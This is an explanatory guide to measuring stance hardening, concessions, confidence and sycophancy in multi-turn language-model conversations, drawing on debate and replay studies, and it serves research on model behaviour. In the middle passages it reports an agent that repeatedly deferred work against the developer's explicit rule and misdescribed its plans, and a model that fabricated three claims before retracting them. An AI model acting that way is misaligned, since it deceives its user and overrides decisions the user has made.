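Each label needs its own kappa. Kappa is especially hard to interpret for the label that records which side a reason favours, because most reasons favour the stance. If both readers put 90% of reasons on that side, they would agree 82% of the time by chance, and an observed agreement of 85% would give a kappa of only 0.17. Kappa for this label is undefined in the street conversation alone, because every reason falls on one side and chance agreement is 100%. The readers should therefore pool many transcripts, including some in which the model changed its position.

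Some questions are too vague for this exercise. Robinson and colleagues asked seven crowdworkers to compare each pair of debate excerpts and pick the one in which a given speaker was more persuasive. Agreement was 0.188 on Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure where 0 also means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The overall ranking of debaters was still stable across most groups of raters because it averaged thousands of judgements, but two people reading one transcript have far too few judgements to average out their disagreements.

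Judging reasons by their persuasiveness may also favor the wrong ones. All nine model set-ups ranked above all thirteen humans for persuasiveness. A human came first when the ranking depended on who conceded or withdrew a claim, but the debating models judged for themselves whether they had lost, so that second ranking is shaky. Asking whether a reason answers the objection is more useful than asking whether it is convincing.

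### Using a language model as the judge

An LLM judge can code far more text than two people can. The reviewer should treat it as a third reader, give it the same written rules and the same list of reasons, and calculate its kappa against each person.

The reviewer should hide the order of the turns from the judge. If the judge's instructions mention escalation, it may label late replies as defensive because they are late, which would confirm the reviewer's hypothesis regardless of what the replies contain. The reviewer can pair each objection with the reply that followed it, remove the turn numbers, shuffle the pairs and send each one separately. The reviewer should also mask phrases like "as I said earlier", which reveal the order.

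This creates a problem for one of the labels, because whether a reason is new or restated depends on the order. The solution is to show the judge two reasons in random order and ask only whether they make the same point. If they do, a simple program can use the real order to mark the later one as restated. For replacements, the judge decides whether the user's reply rebuts a reason and whether another reason serves the same purpose, and the program checks which came later and whether the model dropped the earlier one.

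Human checks of the judge should also be blind. Sánchez reviewed 84 answers from his document audit without knowing which model had written them, whether irrelevant files had surrounded the evidence, or what the automatic grader had decided. He agreed with all 39 verdicts on which the grader and a second automatic check had agreed. He rejected 4 of the 34 changes the second check had made from fail to pass, each time because the check had been too lenient. Reviewers should sample both agreed and disputed labels, since sampling only one kind would have missed one of these results.

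The same review found a question whose answer key required a detail the question never asked for. The grader marked 12 of 36 attempts correct, and all 12 came from the three companies whose models happened to include the detail. The grader gave identical results on every run, so rerunning it would not have revealed the fault. A judge of reasons could make a similar mistake if its rules credited extra material, because wordy models would then seem to answer more objections.

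### What happened to concessions in twenty-turn debates

The best available counts of this kind come from *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026). Ko and Geiping had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics, including school uniforms, the death penalty and free college, for 20 turns. In the main experiments, one model supported a proposal and the other opposed it. They used the system prompt to tell each model that it "intrinsically" believed a given viewpoint, so the experimenters chose its initial commitment. Some debates paired two copies of the same model, and others paired different models.

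A judge model, GPT-OSS-20B, compared each turn with the one before it and gave weights adding up to 1 to eight kinds of argumentative move. "Concession" meant yielding to the other position or incorporating it. "Counter-evidence" meant introducing new facts or examples against the other speaker's claim. The table gives the average weights as percentages for the first three and last three turns. It also gives the judge's separate score for agreement with the previous turn, from −1 (rejection) to 1 (endorsement).

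| Model | Counter-evidence, early → late | Concession, early → late | Agreement, early → late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 18.9% → 0.3% | 11.5% → 12.6% | 0.12 → 0.53 |
| GPT-4o mini | 11.6% → 0.5% | 18.9% → 4.4% | 0.49 → 0.85 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 14.3% → 1.3% | 14.8% → 7.2% | 0.37 → 0.80 |
| Grok 4.1 | 24.2% → 8.4% | 7.1% → 2.2% | −0.12 → 0.36 |
| Nemotron | 10.8% → 0.9% | 7.9% → 1.1% | 0.80 → 0.90 |
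| Qwen 3.5 | 18.7% → 0.8% | 8.4% → 7.4% | 0.15 → 0.84 |

Agreement rose in all six models, while counter-evidence fell in all six and concessions fell in five. For the most part, the models had stopped arguing, so they had fewer claims to attack and fewer points to concede. Someone who saw only the counter-evidence and concession columns might wrongly conclude that the models had hardened their positions.

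Other labels show what replaced the arguments. Social or transitional text without an argument rose from 1.5% to 50.6% of GPT-4o mini's turns, and comments about the conversation itself rose from 6.5% to 47.6% of Claude Haiku's. In one debate about school uniforms, GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash Lite ended up repeatedly thanking and praising each other. Those turns still contained plenty of words, so a word count would not have revealed the lack of argument.

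This is a good reason to divide by the number of objections rather than the number of turns. A model that answers the only objection raised near the end of a debate is no less responsive than when it answered five out of five earlier.

The eight categories also don't exactly match the procedure above. "Elaboration", which means extending an earlier claim without opposing it, rose in four models. But a model can extend its own claim or its partner's, and only extending its own counts as accumulation. The share of elaboration therefore can't measure accumulation unless each point is also labelled with the side it favours.

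Friendlier text doesn't necessarily mean a softer stance, either. Ko and Geiping also had the models answer a questionnaire about their stance after each turn. When different models debated each other, Gemini, GPT and Qwen tended to move towards neutral, but Grok reported a strongly supportive stance throughout, even though its agreement score had risen. None of the six models is a current flagship, and no real user was present, so the rates may not carry over to conversations with people.

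### A confession that changed nothing, and a retraction

Two documented sessions show why the reviewer has to keep reading after a concession. Both are single-user accounts, so they are useful as examples but don't show how often either outcome occurs.

In an account published by O'Reilly, a technology publisher, a developer describes spending weeks using Claude Cowork, an Anthropic tool, to plan a software release and direct another agent. He had told it that every outstanding fix would go into the current release and that there was no deadline, but its proposals kept moving some of the work to a later version that nobody had planned. When he asked what "carry-forward" meant, its reply acknowledged that it had been inventing a future release and called the term "sleight-of-hand".

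Within a day, the model had deferred 11 of 15 findings from a code review. The developer objected, and it confessed again. The next morning, it proposed releasing the software with seven known bugs listed for later. It cited his rule against deferrals as support, arguing that the alternative was to defer the bugs silently. In the coding scheme, the stance is "defer some of the work", and the appeal to the rule replaces the discredited "carry-forward". Both confessions get "nothing" in the column for what changed. A search for the phrase "carry-forward" would have missed the replacement, so reviewers should code the content of each reason rather than its wording.

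The account is weaker evidence that the stance hardened. The developer had Cowork search about six weeks of chats for occasions when it had pressed him to defer work, and it found more than a dozen. It didn't count the occasions when it had followed the rule, so the search can't show whether the rate rose. The other agent also offered to defer work, although it couldn't see the planning conversation. The model may therefore tend to defer work regardless of the reasons it gave earlier.

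Sánchez describes a different outcome in a September 2026 session, when Anthropic's Fable 5 was helping him prepare his paper. The model gave accurate tables of results alongside three unsupported claims. It misdescribed what one of his scripts did. It falsely stated that the paper had no way of testing questions that need many linked look-ups. It then ranked the ways hostile reviewers might attack the paper, based on a set of compared models it had never verified.

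A reader would probably split that analysis into many separate points, but they all depended on the same unverified description and would fail if it were wrong. It helps to note such dependencies in the list, because ten points that share one premise give much less support than ten independent ones.

Sánchez noticed inconsistencies, challenged the model and checked the source documents himself. About 50 minutes after the first false claim, the model named and withdrew all three false claims, writing, "The tables were real; the fabrications were mine." It added that it had invented the statements to sound complete. Readers can check the retraction against the documents, but they can't check the model's explanation of its motive, so that explanation belongs in the list as another unverified claim.

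The sessions differ in too many ways to show that checking sources produces a real retraction. Sánchez was disputing facts that his files could settle, while the developer was fighting a recurring choice about what to do next. The retraction also named particular claims, so a reader can strike out three rows, whereas the confession about "carry-forward" described a habit and could sound sincere even if no bug was moved back into the release. Sánchez's account ends with the admission, so it doesn't show whether similar claims returned later. A reviewer should wait until the model next faces a comparable decision before filling in the column for what changed. In the developer's case, that took less than a day.

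## Tracking a stance from turn to turn

A list of reasons shows whether they accumulated, but the reviewer needs a *stance score* for each reply to see whether the position moved too. The score is a number for how strongly the model supports one fixed sentence. In the street conversation, the sentence could be "The town should close its main street to cars", scored from 0 (certainly not) to 100 (certainly), with 50 for no view either way. The wording has to stay the same throughout, because a model's support for "Close the street" could stay level while its support for "full closure is the only responsible option" rises.

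The scores can come from the model itself or from an LLM judge that reads its replies. Either way, rising scores show only that stated confidence rose. Testing whether the stance has become harder to change requires replay with a matched control.

### Asking the model for a number

The reviewer copies the conversation up to a given reply, asks the model for a score in the copy, records the score and deletes the copy. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, used a version of this when they tried to argue six models out of correct answers. After each persuasive message, they asked the model a separate yes-or-no question, read the probability of the first word of its answer, and kept the exchange out of the conversation so that it couldn't influence later turns. The precaution seems wise, because asking the models for a confidence score made them abandon their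 answers sooner. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that asking for confidence left accuracy unchanged on eight single-question tasks, so the question may do harm only when someone keeps arguing with the model.

A model's stated confidence may reflect its commitment to an answer more than the answer's correctness. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) had models answer questions and state their confidence. In a separate step, each model chose between showing its answer to a user and saying "I don't know". In four models that answered without extended reasoning, stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. When the models gave their confidence in words, the median gap was 0.13 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction. Four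 reasoning models showed the same pattern. Stated confidence therefore suits a study of hardening, since willingness to stand by an answer is close to what the reviewer wants to know. But a rise in it is poor evidence that the model has learned anything, and choosing to show an answer to a user is different from keeping that answer when challenged.

Several things besides willingness to stand by an answer affect the number:

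- **The ceiling.** In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), models began discussions with an average stated confidence of 99.5% when they were right and 97.2% when they were wrong. A stance that starts there can harden with almost no change in the score.
- **The scale and the wording.** *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that models mostly use a few round numbers, and that they still crowded near the top when the scale ran from 60 to 100. A rise from 85 to 90 may be a single notch. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that rewording the confidence question disturbed the scores more than rewording the request for an answer did, so the reviewer should fix the question in advance.
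- **The user's tone.** In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, praise raised stated confidence most, but criticism also raised it, and so did irrelevant remarks. An annoyed user could thus produce the very rise that a reviewer takes for defensiveness.
- **The surrounding text.** *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that models gave the same piece of reasoning higher confidence, on average, when the context contained additional material.

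A placebo turn, which adds no information, can show how much of a rise in confidence comes from the conversation merely continuing. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, tested five confidence measures on four open models playing guessing games in which each turn added a clue. At some turns they replaced the clue with an empty exchange, such as "Is this a valid hint?" and "Yes." Real clues changed confidence significantly in 27 of 40 comparisons, and empty exchanges in 18.

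Stated confidence usually changed little after an empty exchange, one that contained no information, but it was erratic in other ways. In one game, Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence fell 9.3 points after a useful clue. Another method reads the probability the model assigns to "True" when asked whether its answer is correct. By this measure, Qwen2.5-72B's confidence rose 14.6 points after an empty exchange. These models date from 2024, but the empty exchange is an easy control to run and would work on any model. In the street conversation, the reviewer could replace the report about takings with "Thanks, I've read that" and see how much the score still rises.

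The reviewer can also change who appears to have given the answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes a method that puts the same multiple-choice answer in either the model's own turn or the user's message, and asks the model how confident it is that the answer is correct. Any difference between the two confidence scores comes from the change of speaker and the small wording changes that go with it.

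### Having a judge score each reply

An LLM judge can score old transcripts after the original model has been withdrawn, and the scoring can't affect the conversation. But the judge scores text, so a model that only switches to firmer wording will appear to have hardened its position. The two methods can also disagree, as they did about Grok in Ko and Geiping's debates.

The judge should report what position the reply states. If the judge instead rates how likely the claim is to be true, a persuasive reply may change the judge's opinion, and the series will record that opinion rather than the stated position.

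The judge should also see each reply in a fresh context, with the turn numbers hidden, as for the coding of reasons. *AMEL* (2026) gave judges a history of 5 to 50 earlier verdicts, either 90% "yes" or 90% "no", and measured how far this shifted their next verdict. The effect didn't grow with the length of the history, so even a few earlier scores may bias the next one.

### When both sides of a debate expect to win

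*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) provides the clearest record of confidence rising turn by turn. Ten models debated six policy motions over three rounds (opening, rebuttal and closing). After each of its speeches, a model bet from 0 to 100 on its own chance of winning and explained the bet in private notes. Each of the four setups had 60 debates and produced 120 series of bets, one per debater. In one setup, different models debated each other. In the other three, each model debated a copy of itself. In one of these three, the models were told that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, and in another, each debater saw its opponent's bets.

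| Setup | Opening | Rebuttal | Closing | Debates in which both sides ended above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Identical models | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Identical models, told that the odds were even | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Identical models, bets visible to both | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% | 33.3% |

Only one side can win, so two opponents' chances of winning can't add up to more than 100%. If both made the average closing bet of 83.3%, their estimates would add up to 166.6%.

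Every debate has one winner and one loser, so the average chance of winning across all debaters is 50%, and an average bet of 83.3% is about 33 points too high. In a single debate, both debaters could reasonably think they were ahead, because each placed its closing bet after writing its own closing speech but before reading its opponent's. This difference in information can't explain the gap in the averages, because the average chance of winning doesn't depend on what the debaters have read.

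The same argument applies to the models that knew the odds were even. Their opening bets averaged exactly 50%, ranging from 36% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for GPT-4o mini. By the end, their average bet had risen seven points, and no information about the debate could justify a rise in the average. Most of the rise had occurred by the rebuttal, and the final 1.3-point increase was not statistically significant.

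However, the bets don't directly measure a stance, because Prasad and Nguyen assigned the sides, and a debater can think a motion is foolish and still expect to win with it. Each model also bet right after its own speech, when its best arguments were the most recent text in the context. The study had no condition in which models read the opponent's speeches but wrote none of their own, so it doesn't show whether producing arguments causes the rise.

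Some evidence suggests that the number depends on what the model has just considered. When models were prompted to think about why the opponent could win as well as why they themselves would, the rise shrank to about 3 points. When they were told, falsely, that the opponent was highly skilled, the rise was 6.7 points. The bets also didn't match the private notes in 20.4% of cases where both sides could see the bets and the notes contained a numerical estimate.

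Studies from 2026 mostly change this design instead of repeating it, and they use tasks with known answers. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), copies of the same small model debated for three rounds. Afterward, their average reported confidence ranged from 84.7% to 97.9%, while their accuracy ranged from 43.8% to 59.9%. Models that were right reported at most 2.4 points more confidence than models that were wrong. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) found that second-round confidence correlated at 0.69 with first-round confidence but only 0.10 with correctness. So confidence in a debate seems to carry over from one round to the next without becoming a much better indicator of correctness.

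Rising confidence can be justified, though. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), judges who heard only one adviser became more confident, from 57.4% to 73.4%, while their accuracy fell. In debates within one subtopic, judges who heard both sides also became more confident, from 58.2% to 67.9%, and their accuracy improved. Without an answer key, the two increases in confidence would look much the same.

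Some of the confidence in published confidence series may also come from the experimenters' instructions. In *CRAwDAD*, Vamosi and Forkert (2026) told the model that spoke first to be more self-confident, because in early trials the models doubted their answers and took much longer to respond.

### The Martingale Score

Questions about main streets have no known correct answers, so a test of rational updating that doesn't need them would be useful. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) derives one from a basic fact about probability.

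Suppose a reasoner gives a claim a probability of 0.6 and is about to read a report. The report is equally likely to be favourable, which would raise the probability to 0.8, or unfavourable, which would lower it to 0.4. The average of 0.8 and 0.4 is 0.6, which is where the reasoner started. This has to be so. A reasoner who expected to end up at 0.7 would already have grounds for believing 0.7 and should move there at once. In general:

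P(claim) = P(favourable) × P(claim given favourable) + P(unfavourable) × P(claim given unfavourable)

The left side is the present belief and the right side is the expected next belief. If b is the present belief and Δb is the next belief minus b, the expected value of Δb is zero, whatever b is. A series with this property is a *martingale*. An update can be large, but the present belief doesn't predict whether updates will raise or lower it on average.

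The test collects many pairs of b and Δb and fits a straight line through them:

Δb = β₀ + β₁ × b + error

The Martingale Score, M, is the estimated slope:

M = Σ (Δbᵢ − mean Δb)(bᵢ − mean b) / Σ (bᵢ − mean b)²

The numerator of this fraction corresponds to the covariance of Δb and b, which equals the expected value of Δb × b minus the product of their expected values. If the expected update is zero at every level of b, both terms are zero, and so is the slope. A positive slope means that high beliefs tend to rise and low beliefs tend to fall. He and colleagues call this pattern belief entrenchment.

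GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick reasoned about more than 100 questions per setup, either alone in a chain of thought or in a debate with a copy of themselves. They had no system prompt, a prompt to think critically, or one to argue only for their existing belief. GPT-4o was also the judge and gave a probability after every step. The table counts the slopes across the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

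| Questions | Average slope, chain of thought | Positive slopes, chain of thought | Positive slopes, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of real events | 0.037 | 18 of 18 | 6 of 18 |
| Contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView | 0.103 | 18 of 18 | 17 of 18 |
| Whether a conference should accept a paper | 0.086 | 15 of 18 | 18 of 18 |

Of the 54 chain-of-thought slopes, 51 were positive. For every model and prompt, the chain-of-thought slope was steeper on contested opinions than on forecasts, and policy stances are more like the opinions. In the forecasting debates, no slope differed significantly from zero.

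The three negative chain-of-thought slopes all came from paper reviews under the prompt to argue only for the existing belief. This is odd because that prompt should produce the most entrenchment. The ceiling may again be the reason, since a belief that starts near 0 or 1 has little room to become more extreme. The average of 0.086 for paper reviews also seems to be based on absolute values. With the minus signs kept, the 18 reported slopes average 0.057.

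Telling a model to think critically made little difference. The average score across all the tests was 0.072 with that prompt, 0.075 with no prompt and 0.082 with the prompt to defend the existing belief.

He and colleagues also checked whether the score predicts accuracy. On forecasts, setups with slopes further from zero made worse predictions. They could not show this for paper reviews and suggest that acceptance decisions are too noisy to serve as correct answers.

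### A worked example of drift

The slopes look small because they describe a single reasoning step. Suppose the slope is 0.10 and the neutral point, where the expected update is zero, is 0.5. The expected update is then 0.10 × (b − 0.5), so every step multiplies the distance from 0.5 by 1.1. After n steps:

bₙ = 0.5 + (b₀ − 0.5) × 1.1ⁿ

A belief that starts at 0.55, which is 0.05 above neutral, is at 0.555 after one step and at 0.5 + 0.05 × 2.59, or about 0.63, after ten. A belief that starts at 0.45 falls to about 0.37 in the same ten steps, so the gap between the two runs grows from 10 points to 26 without any evidence. With the average slope for forecasts, 0.037, the first belief would reach only about 0.57.

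This calculation assumes no noise, but real updates scatter widely around the line, so a single run could easily go the other way. It also assumes the same slope at every level of belief, which can't be true indefinitely, because the formula would push the belief past 1 at the 25th step.

### What else produces a slope

The score describes a collection of cases and shouldn't be applied to a single conversation. One transcript provides only a few pairs of b and Δb, all about the same question, and there may be good reasons for a belief to rise from 0.6 to 0.9. A reviewer could instead calculate the score across a hundred conversations with the same model.

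He and colleagues also measured belief within a model's own reasoning, with no user present. Users bring new information and tend to object to whatever the model has just said. If the objections are good and the model had not already accounted for them, its belief should move back towards the middle, making the slope negative. A slope of zero across user turns could therefore mean that the model is giving good objections too little weight.

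Even within a model's own reasoning, several things can tilt the line without any entrenchment:

- **The model reveals its view gradually.** A chain of thought may open with an even-handed survey and a slight lean, and end with a firm verdict that the model would have given at the start if asked. The judge sees a belief grow from 0.55 to 0.9, although only the wording has changed.
- **The model starts underconfident.** Suppose that 80% of the claims it rates at 0.6 are true, and 20% of the claims it rates at 0.4. Good evidence will then, on average, push the first group up and the second group down. The slope is positive because the starting beliefs were too timid, and the updates themselves are improvements.
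- **The judge knows the ending.** The judge read all the steps of an argument in one pass and filled in the beliefs together. If it scored an opening sentence slightly higher because it could see a confident "yes" further down, the opening score would "predict" a rise that it had partly borrowed from the ending.
- **The judge makes random errors.** These push the slope down. If a starting score is too high by accident, the next one will probably be lower, which looks like an update towards the middle. Suppose the true starting beliefs have a standard deviation of 20 points and the judge's errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 5. A model with a true slope of 0.06 would then score about zero.

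Random errors would make positive slopes harder to find, so they count in favour of He and colleagues' result. The other three possibilities weaken it, but nobody seems to have measured by how much.

He and colleagues also instructed the judge to give its own assessment "as an independent third-party observer", so the scores show how far the reasoning would convince GPT-4o, which may differ from how strongly the tested model held the view. They validated the judge by comparing its scores with those of two human evaluators (correlations of 0.88 and 0.72) and three other models (0.75 to 0.78). However, each evaluator rated 20 questions or fewer, and these correlations concern levels of belief. Two raters can largely agree on which questions deserve high scores and still disagree about whether a belief changed between steps four and five.

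The slope also misses uniform shifts. If every belief rises by ten points regardless of where it started, the slope is zero and the intercept, β₀, captures the whole rise. Prasad and Nguyen's debaters showed a similar pattern, with average rises of 7 to 11 points from quite different starting levels. Both numbers should be zero for a rational reasoner, so a reviewer should report both.

None of the six models is current, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the test on newer ones. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the martingale property to a series of self-generated answers from a model. The same idea would suit transcripts in which a user keeps repeating a question without adding information, since the model can't be responding to new information if its answers drift systematically.

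### When more context loosens a stance

A longer conversation doesn't always entrench a position. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models the same question before and after a task. In one set of tests, pairs of models spent ten rounds discussing 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety-related requests, either in a two-sided debate or with one model trying to persuade the other. In another, models answered 51 political survey questions before and after reading political books and documents of up to 80,000 words or researching the same topics online.

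Geng and colleagues also measured behaviour by giving the model a task in which each available action implied a position. For example, a model whose answers favour a ban on single-use plastics might still order plastic cutlery. The table shows how often the second answer or action differed from the first. The persuasion figures are for attempts that relied on factual information.

| Model | Debate: belief / behaviour | Persuasion: belief / behaviour | Reading: belief / behaviour | Research: belief / behaviour |
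|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% / 40.6% | 72.7% / 43.3% | 13.5% / 10.1% | 1.7% / 9.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% / 40.0% | 27.2% / 37.8% | 18.4% / 17.8% | 10.6% / 14.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% / 17.8% | 24.4% / 19.4% | 6.7% / 15.6% | 5.3% / 10.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% / 23.9% | 37.8% / 25.0% | 12.2% / 9.1% | 10.1% / 8.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not tested | Not tested | 13.0% / 25.6% | 9.5% / 23.6% |
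| Grok 4 | Not tested | Not tested | 27.2% / 23.3% | 10.8% / 24.7% |

These rates count every change of answer, including any that would have happened if the model had been asked the same question twice. This chance variation may account for much of the small rates for research, but it is unlikely to explain why GPT-5 changed its answer in more than half of the debates.

In the debate and persuasion tests, Geng and colleagues also recorded agreement on a scale from 0 to 100 and counted movement away from the original position as positive. The average change was positive for every model and every style of persuasion, from 8.6 to 35.6 points, so the models softened on average, though they may have hardened in some conversations. A model that starts at 95 can harden by at most 5 points but soften by up to 95, so even random changes would produce a positive average.

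This is compatible with the debates in which every group of models grew more confident, because the two studies asked different questions. Prasad and Nguyen asked each debater, just after it had spoken for its side, whether it would win, while Geng and colleagues asked the original question again. A model could expect to win a debate and also move towards its opponent's view, so a reviewer who wants to track a stance should ask about the stance itself.

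The cause of the shifts remains unclear. To test whether particular facts caused them, Geng and colleagues hid the sentences most relevant to each survey question, up to 200 at a time. Grok 4's rate of change after reading conservative texts was 90.0% with the full text and between 83.3% and 90.0% with sentences hidden. The researchers concluded that a text's general framing matters more than specific information. But each percentage covers only three texts and ten questions, and the results for progressive texts varied widely, from 53.4% to 83.3%.

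In the persuasion tests, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 changed their stated beliefs mostly in the early rounds, but their behaviour kept changing as the conversation went on. An agent's actions may therefore still be shifting after its stated position has settled, so they need a separate series of scores.

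## Testing whether stated positions and reasons resist pushback

An experimenter can test whether a model's own earlier words made its position harder to change by replaying the conversation with only those words altered and comparing how often the answer then changes. A rising stance score can't show whether the earlier words had that effect.

### Showing or hiding the first answer

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) reduced the earlier turn to a single letter. The figures come from this preprint; *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a later version in 2026.

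Experimenters asked Google's Gemma 3 12B two-option questions about the latitude of cities, such as whether Ban Pa Sak lies at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees. A second prompt repeated the exchange, either showing the model's answer or replacing it with "xx". It also included advice from a fictitious second language model, whose stated accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%. The advice agreed with the first answer, opposed it, or was blank. Gemma then gave a final answer. The experimenters tested each of 2,000 questions under all 36 combinations of these conditions.

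A "change of mind" is a final answer that differs from the first, even if the model couldn't see the first. Across all kinds of advice, Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of trials when the first answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. The table separates blank advice from opposing advice and adds GPT-4o, which answered harder versions of the questions.

| Model | Blank advice, hidden → shown | Opposing advice, hidden → shown |
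|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | about 12% → 0% | 85.0% → 39.2% |
| GPT-4o | 35.2% → 0.7% | 87.9% → 83.8% |

(The 12% follows from the reported averages.) Blank advice gives the model nothing new, so changes in that column come from random variation and small differences in the prompt. Subtracting them leaves the effect of the opposing advice. For Gemma, this effect was about 73 points with the answer hidden and 39 with it shown, so seeing its answer made Gemma less likely to yield to opposing advice. For GPT-4o, the effect was 53 points with the answer hidden and 83 with it shown. Showing the answer almost eliminated GPT-4o's changes after blank advice but did little to reduce its changes after opposing advice. Kumaran and colleagues suspect a ceiling effect, because GPT-4o yielded to nearly all opposing advice in both conditions.

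They also measured confidence from the probability the model assigned to each answer letter, which added nothing to the transcript. Seeing its own answer raised Gemma's confidence in that answer by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the answer contained no new information about the city. With the answer hidden and the advice blank, its confidence almost exactly matched the value given by probability theory. In later work, Kumaran found that these probabilities, unlike stated confidence, track evidence and correctness, so the rise is more than a change in how firmly the model words its view.

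The same models also overreacted to opposing advice. Suppose a model is 80% confident in its answer and receives opposing advice from a source that is right 70% of the time. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to about 63%. With its first answer hidden, Gemma's confidence fell on average 2.58 times as far as the rule prescribes. At that rate, the model in this example would drop to about 37% and change its answer. Gemma gave agreeing advice only slightly too much weight, with a ratio of 1.10.

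Too much attachment to its own answer raises a model's confidence in that answer, and too much sensitivity to opposing advice lowers it, so the two errors can cancel out. When the larger Gemma 3 27B saw both its own answer and opposing advice, its final confidence was on average within 0.01 of the ideal. A reviewer who checked only that condition would miss that the model made both errors.

### Why a visible answer is harder to change

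Copying is the simplest explanation for why a model keeps its earlier answer. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues asked a model which of two two-digit numbers was even, a task it could do perfectly, and sometimes planted the wrong answer in its earlier turn. The model changed the planted wrong answer in 74.5% of trials and its own correct answer in 8.8%, so it was answering the question again and not merely copying. It still kept the wrong answer in about a quarter of trials. Advice favouring the wrong answer in some of those trials may explain part of this, but some copying remains possible.

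The effect remains when the relevant facts are in the prompt, so competition between the prompt and what a model learned in training doesn't explain it. Kumaran and colleagues invented 400 cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so that the facts and the earlier answer were both in the context. Gemma changed its answer in 17.2% of trials when its earlier answer was shown and 33.2% when it was hidden, about the same gap as before.

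Finally, they told Gemma that the answer it was shown came from another model. The effect disappeared, with changes in 33.2% of trials when the answer was shown and 31.3% when it was hidden. They concluded that Gemma favours its own answer out of a drive for self-consistency. But the new prompt also said that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which gave Gemma a separate reason to ignore that model's answer.

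Other experiments also suggest that models favor positions they take to be their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* found that six open-weight models were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. In *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), models initially rejected certain positions but became much more likely to endorse them when the prompt presented them as the models' own earlier judgments.

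Ownership can also lead a model to abandon its current answer. *Who Flips?* told models that the argument against their correct answer was their own work from an earlier session, and the rate of switching rose in all seven models, by 7.1 points on average. Models seem to give more weight to any text labeled as their own, even when it contradicts their latest answer.

In *Position Matters More Than Channel*, Ni (2026) found no such dependence on ownership. Ni replayed Qwen3.5-27B's first reply, including its few sentences of reasoning, before giving the model wrong advice. If that reply was correct, the replay removed most of the effect of a bare wrong answer and about half the effect of a wrong answer with a false argument. This was true whether the reply appeared as the model's own turn or as another participant's solution.

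The results may differ because Kumaran and colleagues showed only an answer letter, while Ni showed a worked answer. A letter from an unknown source is weak evidence, but a reader can check a worked answer no matter who wrote it. If so, models would defend a bare position mainly because it is their own, and would treat reasons more like evidence. But the experiments also differed in model, task and wording, so this explanation is only a guess. Replaying the reasons also made errors harder to correct. When Qwen's first answer was wrong, a note stating only the correct answer fixed it in 80% of cases without the replay and only 23% with it.

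### The same transcript with and without pushback

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, ran about 760,000 replays on eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, using a method they call SycoLens. Each replay contains a question, an answer already in the model's turn, and a user message asking for the answer again. In the test version, the message starts with one line of pushback. The matched control deletes that line and leaves every other character unchanged. The effect of the pushback is:

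effect = (share of answers that change with the line) − (share that change without it)

The main questions are 240 short moral stories with no answer key, so they are closer to policy stances than questions about city latitudes are. In one story, the narrator pours water on an open wound to clean it. Claude Sonnet 5 called this acceptable in all 21 fresh attempts and again in the control, but changed its verdict to "wrong" when the user wrote "I've thought about it and I'm fairly confident this was wrong".

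The kind of pushback made a large difference. Huang and Zhang compared lines that state the opposite opinion with lines that only dispute the answer. The table shows the effects, in percentage points, of stating the opposite opinion and of saying "I don't think your answer is right."

| Model | Opposite opinion | Dispute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
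| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Across ten models, the rankings under opinions and under disputes had an average correlation of −0.01. A model that resists one kind of pushback may give in easily to the other, so a single ranking can't describe resistance to both. None of the pushback lines contained evidence, so these tests don't show how the models would respond to a good objection, such as the report about shop takings.

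The effect of the opposite opinion was about 40 points larger on questions where a model's fresh answers were divided than on questions where they were unanimous. Claude Sonnet 5 moved by 91.7 points on its ten most divided questions, compared with 25.5 overall. A comparison between two transcripts about different questions may therefore reflect the questions more than the reasons in the transcripts.

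Some models barely changed their answers. Claude Opus 5 held its position even on questions where it was divided, and GPT-6 Astra, which Huang and Zhang added later, changed its first answer twice in 24,000 replays. If a model never abandons an answer it gave without reasons, adding reasons can't make that answer any firmer, so testing these models would need a stronger challenge.

Astra's results hint that hidden reasoning may make a model less likely to change its answer. OpenAI's interface returns this reasoning in encrypted form, and the experimenters normally sent it back with each replay. On the six questions where Astra was most uncertain, it changed its answer under pressure in 8 of 360 replays without the reasoning and in none with it. All eight changes came from three questions, so the difference could easily be chance.

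### How often a model would change its answer anyway

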